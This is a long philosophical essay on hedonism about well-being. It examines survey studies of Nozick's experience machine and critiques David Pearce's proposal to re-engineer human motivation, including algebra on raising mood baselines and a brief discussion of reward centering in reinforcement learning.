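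The bolder conclusion doesn't follow. Our taste for sugar exists because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, but that doesn't make having children the only good thing about eating cake. The psychology is doubtful too. Silverstein says we come to want many things besides pleasure, and claims only that happiness gave us those wants. So the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is not quite fair when it objects that he has to assume people pursue nothing but pleasure, which their refusals seem to disprove. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod are a better counterexample, since apparently no pleasure had taught them to want it. Silverstein allows that happiness may be only a large part of what explains our desires. That is enough for his first conclusion, but the bolder one requires all our desires to lead back to happiness.

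How a desire began doesn't change what it is about. Even if he is right that the violinist learned to love audiences because applause felt good, she now wants an audience, and a simulation doesn't give her one.

Silverstein also suspects that people who reject the machine are judging something other than well-being. A life in a tank may strike them as ugly, or as a waste of human abilities, and still be good for the person living it. James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, had already said that he would choose reality because it would make his own life better. Silverstein replies that nobody can cleanly separate these judgements by introspection. He is probably right, which makes people's rejection of the machine weaker evidence against hedonism.

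### Whether a machine could supply the pleasures of love

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) agrees that plugging in might not be best for us, which is unusual for a hedonist, and says that hedonism can explain why. He thinks the most intense and varied pleasures are those of love and friendship, and that a person may need real love to feel them fully. Friends who only pretend to care will get things slightly wrong, by being too patient or too impatient, or by missing chances to comfort or amuse. It might take someone years to realise what was missing, but she would enjoy her life less all along. Bramble's example is the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who has unknowingly lived among actors since birth and is drawn at once to the only woman on the set who really likes him. Nobody in or behind Nozick's machine loves the person in the tank, so the machine might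 fail in the same way.

The obvious reply is that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick's 1989 version lists the experience of loving someone and being loved in return among those the machine can provide. Bramble accepts that a good enough machine might provide that experience, and says we should then plug in. If this still sounds wrong, he thinks it is because we can't picture how such a machine would work.

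To get round that difficulty, Bramble invents the Same-Experiences Machine. It calculates how the universe would have gone if a person had stayed out of the tank, then feeds her precisely the experiences she would have had. This works only if the universe is deterministic. The violinist would experience all the same concerts. It seems to Bramble that plugging in makes no difference to her well-being, though he admits that not everyone will agree. A hedonist has to count the two lives as equally good. Finding out whether most people do would take a survey.

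Bramble also challenges Nozick to explain why, if we value contact with reality as such, losing other people should matter so much more than losing the rest of it. Many people say they would happily enter a shared machine with their friends, or enter the original one if they had no friends or faced solitary confinement. Nozick found the shared machine less objectionable than the solitary one, but still objectionable. A simpler answer is that people care about particular parts of reality, with most caring more about their friends than about mountains, and don't care much about reality in general.

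### How many people ignore the rules

Bramble's first argument resembles a common mistake among readers of thought experiments, who often can't or won't accept the stipulations. Psychologists call this imaginative resistance. For example, readers worry that the machine will break down, even though they've been told it won't.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students and asked for the reasons behind their choices. Sixty-six of the students, about 84 percent, preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of those who refused the machine showed imaginative resistance. Weijers judged that another 10 percent had overactive imaginations, for instance because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia's objection to this second category has some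 merit, because the machine's artificiality is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

Even without those answers, about 37 students refused and 13 accepted, so nearly three-quarters still refused. This count favors the critics because it keeps all the acceptances, however poor the reasons for them. Imaginative failure makes the refusals less reliable as evidence, but it doesn't explain most of them.

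Trained philosophers do no better. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which the encyclopedia describes, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality showed some failure of imagination, compared with 39 percent of other people. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version of the story to the next. One of them explained, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." This answer breaks the rules of Nozick's question, because the husband and son could have machines of their own, but it makes quite clear what the respondent wants.

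### Offering people a way out of the machine

The most influential rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, links it to the finding that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. In one experiment he describes, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10 percent swapped when they could, although with random gifts about half should have preferred the other one. In another, two groups of electricity customers with different combinations of price and reliability chose among six such combinations. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and 6 percent preferred the other group's.

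Refusing the machine means keeping one's present life, so the bias would favour refusal. One way to check is to ask people whether they would leave a machine they were already in, a reversal Adam Kolber used in 1994. In experiments published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard gave students versions of a reversed scenario, in which they imagined learning from a reliable source that they had lived their whole life in a machine and could now unplug. Each version went to 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Most of the percentages below come from a report in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

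| What the students learned about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 41% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued reality very highly, most of them would have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that they value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. He repeats the argument in a chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), and adds that people dislike risk and that users of the online world Second Life find meaning there. But those users share Second Life with other people, so it is closer to Bramble's shared machine than to Nozick's tank.

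The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 percent as the general effect of reversing the choice, but that figure comes from the version with the prison, which almost anyone would avoid. The versions with no prison and no mansion are better comparisons, and roughly half of the students chose reality in those.

This is too many for status quo bias to be the whole explanation. Suppose people cared only about pleasure and familiarity, and that familiarity was strong enough to make 84 percent of them turn down extra pleasure. When the machine was the familiar option and reality offered no extra pleasure, fewer than 16 percent should have chosen reality, but about half did. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of students were different and De Brigard's were small. With 24 people, a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true figure of 40 or 70. Some people may also have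 chosen to leave the machine because they were curious. Rowland (2017) makes the related point in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard did not remove status quo bias, since the machine is the status quo in his scenarios.

Basil Smith published other criticisms in 2011. As Weijers summarises, Smith complained about the small samples and the lack of detail about procedure, and argued that the reversed choice doesn't truly mirror Nozick's because anyone who unplugs also loses everyone they have ever known. Smith ran his own surveys on a broader range of people in two countries. When he stressed that respondents would have to start a new life in reality, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships inflates the apparent bias, but thinks a good deal of bias would remain without it.

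Smith also doubts that any survey can work here, because people filling in a form can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. That reply is reasonable if the survey is meant to find out what is good for people, but less convincing if it is meant to predict what they would choose.

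### Boris and his two lives

Weijers tried to build a version that favoured neither side. In it, a stranger named Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Respondents had to say which choice was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on everyone else. Of 77 students, 54.5 percent picked the machine.

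Weijers reached this version in steps, and the slides for his 2018 talk give the effect of each. Removing distractions from Nozick's wording, while still asking people about their own lives, cut the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead cut it by another 12. Giving the stranger a past divided evenly between the machine and reality, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, cut it by 12 more. He had found a gap of the same size in 2011, when about 60 percent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris if he had the divided past, and about 48 percent of 93 students chose it if he did not.

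So Weijers is justified in saying that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. The 42 to 35 result is close to even, and less than half of the swing from Nozick's version came from the step that dealt only with the status quo.

Rowland objects that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality. A respondent could believe that reality is good for Boris and still choose the machine for him because it is far more pleasant. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Seventy-three, or 90 percent, chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

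Rowland's survey had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist would want to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this mistake severely undermines the study. However, Rowland had asked everyone to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. People with no preference would also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

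The encyclopedia's other criticism, the "freebie problem", is harder to answer. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so if two lives are equally happy and one is also real, it makes sense to choose the real one in case reality matters. Rowland's respondents may therefore care very little about reality. In Nozick's version, people who refuse give up pleasure, so their refusal is at least some evidence of how much they care. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that a real life can benefit others, unlike a simulated one, and that moral approval of the real life may influence judgements about which is better for the person living it.

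### Pills, friends and pure pleasure

Some surveys vary what people would lose in exchange for the pleasure. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent of participants would enter an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them the pleasure without changing their perception of the world. The pill is more like a baseline shift than like the tank. Someone who takes it still has a real job and real friends, though she may feel cheerful at a funeral. We would expect this result if people objected to losing contact with the world. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, and we can't tell from these numbers which difference had more effect.

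Weijers used his 2018 surveys to test Smith's point about relationships. He recruited Americans online and offered them a single-person machine in which they would meet improved versions of the people they love. Of 140 respondents, 42 percent said they should accept. A second group of 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact, and 68 percent of this group accepted.

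The respondents were choosing for themselves, and both groups would get the same simulated friends, but the second group would be without their real friends even if they refused. A good part of the reluctance to plug in therefore seems to be reluctance to lose particular people. This counts against the idea that we value contact with reality in the abstract, but it doesn't support the idea that we care only about experience. However, real life without friends would also be lonelier, so the second group had more pleasure to gain by plugging in.

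Weijers also found that respondents who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, though he warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for their number. If the link holds up, it suggests that how much people will give up to stay in reality depends on how well their lives are going.

A 2021 study by Kimberly Inglis tested a case closer to the violinist's electrode. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into a machine that produces constant heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about, far below the share who would enter a machine that simulates friends and achievements. But because Inglis asked about all sentient beings, the answers may reflect people's moral views more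 than their sense of what is good for a single person.

### What status quo bias leaves standing

The original argument against hedonism relied on people's refusal to enter the machine and on a single explanation for it. Surveys have since supplied other explanations, such as that some people misread the rules, are attached to what they know, or would miss their friends. The more of the refusals these causes explain, the less reason the refusals give us to think that reality is good for people in itself. They are still some evidence against hedonism, but far from the decisive refutation that philosophers took them to be for more than thirty years.

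A person can choose the machine and still care about reality, just as someone who moves to another city for a better-paid job can still care about the friends she leaves behind. Choosing the machine shows only that its pleasures outweighed whatever she thought reality had to offer. De Brigard's students fit this description. As Rowland observes, 87 percent stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison and only 50 percent when it was Monaco, as we would expect if they valued reality somewhat and pleasure more.

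Status quo bias makes people overvalue what they already have, but it does not turn a preference about the world into a preference about experience. The students who would not swap their mugs wanted to keep their mugs. Likewise, a man who refuses the tank because he can't bear to give up his present life wants to keep his marriage and his house, even if he overvalues both.

There could be people who want only certain kinds of experience, and the machine would fulfil all their desires. To identify them, researchers would have to offer people two lives that feel exactly alike and see who is indifferent between them. Rowland's survey comes closest, although its question was about Boris's good and not the respondents' own wishes. Of the 73 people who chose a real life for him, one thought he might as well have flipped a coin.

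## The case for redesigning motivation that evolution built

Most people want friends, children or a full concert hall, not just the experience of having them. David Pearce thinks evolution in a sense tricked us into wanting these things. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes that we use drugs, and later genetic engineering, to abolish suffering in humans and all other animals and replace it with lifelong well-being.

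Pearce has an ethical argument for this and a practical one. The ethical argument rests on negative utilitarianism, which in his version holds that only preventing and ending suffering matters morally. Few people accept that. The practical argument starts instead from what people already want. He develops it mostly in the book's second chapter, *Why?*, and in outline it runs:

1. Much human striving is a search for felt satisfaction, even when people describe it as a search for love, money or success.
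2. Natural selection tied feelings to particular objects because this spread genes, not because it served the agent.
3. Feedback mechanisms in the brain cut satisfaction short, so getting those objects keeps nobody happy for long.
4. Redesigning the brain directly would deliver satisfaction more reliably than changing the world around it.
5. So redesign is rational by the agent's own ends, and it would also let the agent choose what to enjoy.

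If this argument works, redesign isn't objectionable for replacing the violinist's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy, because it would more directly give her what she wanted all along.

### Encephalisation of emotion

Pearce uses the term "encephalisation of emotion" for the way evolution attached feelings to our representations of people, things and situations. Nerve cells deep in the brain's reward system send fibres up into the cortex, where we form these representations, and give some of them a pleasant or unpleasant tone. We then take the tone to belong to the thing itself, so a baby simply seems lovable and an exam seems frightening. Pearce writes of our genes that "we like most what's good for them", because selection favoured the tones that helped them spread.

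On this account, thoughts are pleasant or unpleasant only because the reward system makes them so, and Pearce infers that we could change the connections between the two. People would then decide what to be happy about, and could fulfil their second-order desires about who they want to become. In one of his examples, which is close to the violinist case, a musician directs extra connections from an enhanced reward system to the parts of the brain that respond to music, and then hears and plays music with more delight than any musician before.

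Another example is a couple who once said they would rather die than hurt each other. Years later the man leaves for a younger woman, perhaps hating himself for it. Pearce suggests that such couples could redesign their brains together so that they always found each other's company uniquely fulfilling. The redesign would preserve a preference that the unaltered brain destroys.

Pearce admits that his neuroscience is "hand-waving". But his argument depends only on the claim that brain mechanisms determine what pleases us and that we could change those mechanisms, which few scientists would dispute. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the related view that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling represents how good or bad something is for the animal in evolutionary terms. If so, Pearce's musician would represent music as better for his genes than it is, and he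 would have no obvious reason to mind that.

### Whether people are after satisfaction

Pearce begins from a version of psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists, economists and philosophers widely accepted the theory in the nineteenth century but widely rejected it in the twentieth. Recent research on emotion has partly restored pleasure's importance.

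Pearce treats the theory as a rule of thumb rather than a law. His main evidence is introspection. He has never caught himself choosing one action when the thought of another was clearly more satisfying. He thinks even someone who dies for their country fits the pattern, because they may find the image of dying for others more satisfying than the image of living on.

But a soldier who gives his life for his comrades feels no satisfaction once he is dead. He found the thought of saving them satisfying, and he wanted them to live. It is easy to confuse finding a thought pleasant with thinking about something pleasant. Someone who wants a pleasant feeling has a reason to take a shortcut to it. The soldier has no such reason, because making him blissful while his comrades died would defeat his purpose. Pearce could reply that "satisfying" covers whatever leads someone to make a choice, but then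 his claim is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to seek bliss.

*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) separates two theories that Pearce's evidence does not distinguish. Both concern ultimate desires, which are desires for things a person wants for their own sake.

- **Inferential hedonism** holds that a person's ultimate desires are all about their own pleasure and pain. The violinist wants to give a concert only because she believes it will please her.
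- **Reinforcement hedonism** holds that ultimate desires can be about anything, but that they last only because pleasure reinforces them. The violinist may want the concert for its own sake, but she would stop wanting it if neither playing nor the thought of playing ever pleased her.

The reinforcing pleasure can come from imagination alone. Garson gives the example of a monk who wants sex all his life but never has any, and whose desire persists because he enjoys thinking about it.

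Pearce's argument requires the inferential theory, but his introspection supports the reinforcement theory at most. If pleasure only sustains the violinist's desire for concerts, pleasure is not what she desires, and an easier source of it does not give her what she wants. Carruthers notes that researchers increasingly see good and bad feeling as a "common currency" for intuitive decisions. That doesn't help Pearce either, because people can use feelings to compare options without the feelings being what they want.

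Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a similar objection in 1726. As Garson explains, Butler thought that our appetites are for external things, and that pleasure is usually a by-product of getting them. A person who cares nothing for music, for example, gets little pleasure from a recital. Butler's theory also predicts that people feel good when they get what they want, so we can't infer hedonism from that fact. His theory doesn't refute hedonism, though, because some pleasures need no earlier desire, and someone might take up music because she expects to enjoy it.

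Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson offered an evolutionary argument in 1998. Suppose natural selection has to make parents look after their children. It could give them an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could give them an ultimate desire for their own pleasure, and wire them to enjoy childcare. Sober and Wilson compare the two designs in three respects:

- **Availability.** Both designs use beliefs and desires, so the necessary mutations were about equally likely to turn up.
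- **Energy.** Wanting a child to eat takes no more calories than wanting to eat.
- **Reliability.** The hedonistic parent stops caring on ceasing to believe that childcare is a source of pleasure. The altruistic parent has no such weakness.

Sober and Wilson conclude that selection is more likely to have produced parents who care about their children for the children's sake. Stephen Stich replies that the hedonistic parent's belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it, which would make that parent as reliable as the altruistic one. Garson answers that the hedonistic design still has an extra part that can go wrong, since a mutation might stop the belief from forming. Even a small difference in reliability can matter over many generations. But nobody has measured this difference, and selection does not always produce the better design, so the argument makes inferential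 hedonism less likely without disproving it.

Direct evidence doesn't settle the matter. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of the drug L-DOPA even though they don't enjoy it much and may know this. But Garson knows of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something and expects no pleasure from it at all.

Pearce's remaining argument is his rule of thumb that a goal people pursue only some of the time is still worth pursuing rationally. He is right. The violinist wants to feel better, so she has a reason to accept anything that would help. But if feeling better is only one of her ends, she has to weigh it against her concerts, and Pearce can no longer tell her that bliss is what she wanted from them.

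### Setting people against their genes without hedonism

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a case for rebelling against our genes that doesn't depend on pleasure. He adopts Richard Dawkins's picture of living things as vehicles that genes have built to copy themselves. What is good for the genes is often good for the vehicle too, since an animal that dies young leaves no offspring, but sometimes the two conflict. The taste for sugar and fat that kept our ancestors alive now makes many people ill. Contraception, by contrast, lets people get what they want while leaving fewer copies of their genes. Stanovich thinks the person's goals should take priority in such conflicts.

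Stanovich argues that people can resist the goals evolution gave them mainly by thinking. On his account, fast, automatic processes often serve old genetic goals, and slower deliberation lets people notice a conflict and override the impulse. He is equally suspicious of goals that people pick up from their culture, because ideas can spread without benefiting those who hold them. He wants people to examine all their goals and keep those that hold up.

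This gives the violinist a reason for some redesign whether or not she seeks pleasure. Suppose she has stage fright, which may descend from a useful fear of angering one's group. It spoils her playing and serves nothing she cares about, so she would be glad to lose it. Her love of an audience may descend from an equally useful wish for status, but she has examined it and wants to keep it. Natural selection helped shape both feelings, so she can't decide which to remove by looking at their origin.

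### Whether an evolved desire is less one's own

Pearce often writes as if the evolutionary origin of our motivation matters. He says encephalisation has "victims", and calls it a delusion that things which reduce our genetic fitness are bad in themselves.

A mother loves her daughter partly because parents who loved their children left more descendants. She still cares about her daughter and not her genes, which she may never have heard of. She is not unknowingly serving her genes either, because genes have no wishes. Evolution shaped her love without regard to her interests, but it shaped her eyesight the same way, and nobody thinks that makes her eyes less her own.

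Pearce also exaggerates how badly evolved feelings serve us. Garson describes experiments by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let rats drink sugar water and made them nauseous hours later. The rats still sought out the sugar water the next time, but they felt sick as soon as they tasted it and soon stopped wanting it. Dickinson thinks the function of pleasure and displeasure is to keep an animal's goals in line with its bodily needs. Learning to avoid what makes it ill is good for the rat and also helps it pass on its genes.

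An evolutionary origin could, however, give us a reason to doubt a judgement about what is valuable. Sharon Street gave the best-known argument for this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced our judgements about value. Suppose some things are valuable regardless of what anyone values. If selection's influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, our judgements could be mostly right only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth. Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than that the judgements simply helped our ancestors to reproduce. She concludes that nothing is valuable independently of what creatures like us value.

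Selection explains the violinist's wish for pleasure as well as her wish for an audience. If this sort of argument discredited her love of concerts, it would also discredit her wish for bliss, and she would have no reason to visit the clinic. Street's own conclusion, that value depends on what people value, discredits neither desire. If it is right, the concerts matter because the violinist values them.

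Pearce would say that feelings are an exception. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), a conversation with Ludwig Raal, he says that the badness of suffering is "self-intimating", meaning that someone in agony knows it is bad without having to work it out, and can't seriously doubt it. He thinks a person who denied that someone else's agony was bad would reconsider if a bridge between their brains let them feel it.

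This is persuasive about agony, although Street argues that a sensation counts as pain partly because whoever feels it is against it, so the badness of pain still depends on an attitude. Even if Pearce is right about agony, he has shown only that feelings matter in themselves, and other things, such as having an audience, might too.

Pearce also debunks some attitudes towards one's own life, telling Raal that each person's sense of being special is an illusion that helped our genes. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), the hedonistic utilitarians Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discuss whether egoism is more open to debunking than concern for everyone. If it is, that suits Pearce's ethics but undermines his practical argument, which appeals to each person's wish to be happy.

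*If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, an unsigned reply to Pearce, argues that a rational person would understand other people's suffering as vividly as their own, and so could not choose it for others any more than for themselves. But a sadist may understand his victim's pain very well and still want it to continue.

### How quickly satisfaction fades

Pearce says that lottery winners, newly-weds and footballers who score a hat-trick in a cup final all find that their joy doesn't last. People adapt to good fortune and drift back to their usual mood, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Pearce traces it to feedback in the brain. When the reward system's dopamine cells release dopamine, receptors on those cells respond by reducing further release, and other neurons inhibit the cells as well. He concludes that attempts to make people happy by improving their surroundings "will invariably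 fail".

In the classic study, published in 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had won nothing. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the others at 3.8, a difference small enough to be chance. But 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 3.0, so even this study found no full return to normal after a disaster. The study was small and did not measure anyone's happiness before the event.

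Later researchers followed the same people for years. Richard Lucas and his colleagues found in German survey data that life satisfaction rose around the time of a wedding and then, on average, returned to its earlier level. After a spell of unemployment it stayed somewhat lower, even among people who had found new jobs. In 2007 Lucas reported that long-term disability brings a lasting drop in life satisfaction.

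Newer evidence on lotteries is less favorable to Pearce. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won less, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on reported happiness was smaller, which helps Pearce somewhat because his claim is about feelings, not about how people rate their lives.

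Meike Bartels's 2015 review of twin studies attributed about a third of the variation in well-being to genetic differences between people. Circumstances could still raise people's moods, just as better diets made people taller even though height is far more heritable.

People adapt fully to some events, partly to others, and hardly at all to a few. Pearce is right that many successes bring less lasting joy than people hope, but he is wrong that improving the world never makes people lastingly happier. Besides, a husband whose excitement fades a year after his wedding still has the marriage he wanted, unless he married for the excitement.

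### Whether redesign would work better

Pearce's most hopeful evidence in 1995 was an accidental discovery from the early 1950s, when doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid and many of them felt exceptionally happy within a few weeks. According to Pearce, most had not been depressed beforehand, their recovery did not explain the change, and they did not develop tolerance to the effect. This is an anecdote with no comparison group, and the patients had just recovered from a deadly disease. Pearce concedes that older drugs of this type can be dangerous without a strict diet, and that most antidepressants do only modestly better than a placebo.

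He also relied on the self-stimulating rats, but he now tells Raal that the "pleasure centers" in those experiments are probably better described as "desire centers". If so, the experiments are not evidence for the lasting pleasure he promises.

In May 2025, Pearce told William Joy in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* that progress in psychiatric drugs had been disappointing. He expects routine gene therapy for mood to be "decades away at best". So the claim that redesign would work more reliably is still a forecast.

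Pearce discusses drugs, electrodes and genetic change with Raal. He prefers genetic change and regards drugs as a stopgap. Parents would make much of this change by choosing genes for their future children. A child born with a sunny temperament may well be glad of it, but the parents would be acting on their own ends. An embryo has no ends, so its redesign can't be rational by its own ends.

Pearce has a better practical argument, which doesn't assume that what people really want is satisfaction. He says that stronger dopamine function would make people more motivated and widen the range of activities they find worthwhile, so they could pursue their old goals "with far greater gusto". More drive would help a violinist who skips her scales. But too much can be dangerous, as Pearce acknowledges when he describes the reckless spending and grandiose ideas of people in manic states. The argument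 also supports only as much redesign as her playing requires, which may be far less than a lifetime of bliss.

### "Only of derivative value"

In the fourteenth of the objections and replies that end his book, Pearce considers why he bothers with love and beauty if happiness is the goal, and whether he mentions them only to win over people with refined tastes. He concedes that today's favourite objects of desire may be "only of derivative value", because the dopamine system is mainly responsible for the happiness they bring. He adds that if the lure of these "idols" persuades people to support his programme, they will have more than served their purpose.

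Elsewhere in the book he promises that everything people enjoyed before will remain available and at least as satisfying, and that the programme demands no revolution in our culture's core values. These promises are hard to reconcile with his fourteenth reply. If a concert matters only for the feeling it produces, then anything that produces the feeling equally well can replace it, and the violinist loses nothing of value if she comes to love something else.

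Pearce's reason for calling these objects derivative is also weak, because what causes an enjoyment is separate from what makes its object worth having. The violinist's ears cause much of her enjoyment of a quartet, but that doesn't make the quartet valuable only as exercise for her ears.

In the same reply, he gives two reasons for continuing to have feelings about things in the world. People who do so can look after themselves, and their descendants may one day need to rescue suffering creatures on other planets. These are reasons to care about something, but not about the violin in particular, since a civilisation could mount rescue missions without music. In another reply he says that the objects of our desires matter "only because they objectively matter to us". On that view the violin matters for as long as people love it, but his programme would let them rewire what they love.

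The same tension remains thirty years later. Pearce told Joy that raising someone's usual mood "doesn't oblige you to change your values, your relationships or your preference architecture". But he called this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and said that in practice the change would transform life beyond our imagination. When Joy asked whether human-like minds have any place in the future, he said no, and that humans should be "reprogrammed or retired".

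Strictly speaking, Pearce doesn't contradict himself, because the violinist could accept a better mood, keep everything else and stop there. But he expects that people won't stop, which limits how far he can appeal to her present ends. Those ends may give her a reason to take the first step, but not to welcome later changes that would discard them.

She might not be able to stop at the first step either. An anonymous academic argues in *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective* that if well-being no longer depended on circumstances, people's desire for liberty and their other values could weaken. Reinforcement hedonism explains how this could happen. If desires last only because pleasure rewards them, pleasure that arrives whatever people do would no longer reinforce a preference for liberty over servitude, or for concerts over having no plans. Pearce replies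 that well-being would still rise and fall with events, but always at a higher level than now.

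## Whether a higher baseline of mood leaves preferences in order

Pearce proposes what he calls information-sensitive gradients of well-being, in which moods would still vary but even the worst feelings would be pleasant. On HedWeb he writes that we learn no more from uniform happiness than from uniform despair, and that people whose mood never varied could get "stuck in a rut". Under his proposal, the violinist would feel merely good instead of ecstatic after a poor recital, and she would learn from that drop what she now learns from disappointment.

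This is a baseline shift, and it looks like the gentlest of the five procedures because it leaves her ranking unchanged. Simple algebra shows when the ranking stays the same.

### Adding to feelings and shrinking them

Suppose a number, u, measures how good each outcome would feel to the violinist, and she always chooses the option with the highest number. A night out is worth 6, an evening at home 5 and an evening of scales 2. The clinic replaces every u with a·u + b. Here b is the amount it adds to everything, and a stretches or shrinks the differences. For any two outcomes x and y, the new difference is:

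(a·u(x) + b) − (a·u(y) + b) = a·(u(x) − u(y))

The b cancels out when two experiences are compared, so as long as a is greater than 0, whatever felt better before still feels better. If a is 1 and b is 10, her three evenings are worth 16, 15 and 12, in the same order as before. If a is 0, as in the uniform bliss Pearce rejects, all three are worth b, and her feelings give her no reason to prefer any of them.

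A small value of a is nearly as bad if people misjudge how good things will feel. Suppose the violinist's estimate of each option is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. She then chooses the night out over the evening at home about 76 percent of the time. If the clinic shrinks all differences to a tenth, this falls to about 53 percent, little better than chance. Her ranking is unchanged, but her choices hardly reflect it.

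If pleasure has a ceiling, the clinic might have to shrink the differences. Robson and Samuelson (2011) assume that it does in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, citing evidence that neurons in the brain's pleasure centres stop responding more strongly once stimulation is high enough. If feelings run from 0 to 10 and the clinic guarantees at least 8, a range of ten points has to fit into two, so a is 0.2. Pearce hopes to raise the ceiling as well, but nobody knows how far it can be raised.

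Robson and Samuelson think the same problem arose in evolution. In their model, natural selection makes feelings most sensitive around the choices an animal is likely to face, and moves that sensitive range as circumstances change. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, similarly treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions, with a reference point that keeps moving. If they are right, the hedonic treadmill that Pearce wants to sabotage helps us tell good options from slightly better ones.

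Escitalopram, a common antidepressant, may make people less responsive to rewards and penalties. Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy volunteers either the drug or a placebo for at least three weeks, and those on the drug responded less to both in a learning task. The trial was short and used a laboratory task, so it doesn't show that the drug muddles people's larger preferences.

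### Learning from a higher baseline

A large b can also cause trouble while an agent is still learning what things are worth. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such a program estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, giving later rewards less weight.

In one example, a program cycles through three situations and earns a reward of 3 once per lap. If it discounts the future only slightly, the situations are worth about 101, 99 and 100. Most of each value is the same constant, so a small error in estimating that constant can hide the differences that matter. If the program first subtracts its average reward, the values are about 1, −1 and 0. Adding a constant to every reward made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect methods that subtract the average.

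Subtracting the average looks a lot like getting used to good fortune. In fact, Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a program's happiness as the amount by which things turn out better than it expected:

happiness = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the total reward the program predicts from a situation onwards, and γ is the weight it gives to the next step relative to this one. Adding b to every reward at first makes the program happier by b. But it soon learns to predict the larger rewards, which raises V everywhere by b/(1 − γ). The changes then cancel, because b + γb/(1 − γ) − b/(1 − γ) = 0. On this definition, the clinic can make the violinist happier only for a while.

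The evidence for the definition is weak, however. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone gambling experiment with 18,420 participants. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the happiness people reported, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up their rewards. They also admit that it doesn't explain why some people have higher baselines than others, the difference Pearce wants to exploit.

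### When some outcomes stay where they were

The algebra depends on the clinic raising every outcome. Suppose going out carries a 10 percent risk of death, and death is worth 0 because the dead feel nothing. The clinic adds 10 to every outcome the violinist survives but leaves death at 0.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 | 15 |
| Go out | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 0 = 14.4 |

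Before the procedure she goes out. Afterwards she stays at home, although a night out still feels better than an evening in. Without the mood boost, going out is better by 0.4 on average, but it carries a one-in-ten chance of death, which would also take away the amount b that the clinic added. Once b exceeds 4, the expected loss of the boost is greater than 0.4, so staying at home is better. If the clinic could add 10 to every outcome, including death, going out would again be better, by 15.4 to 15.

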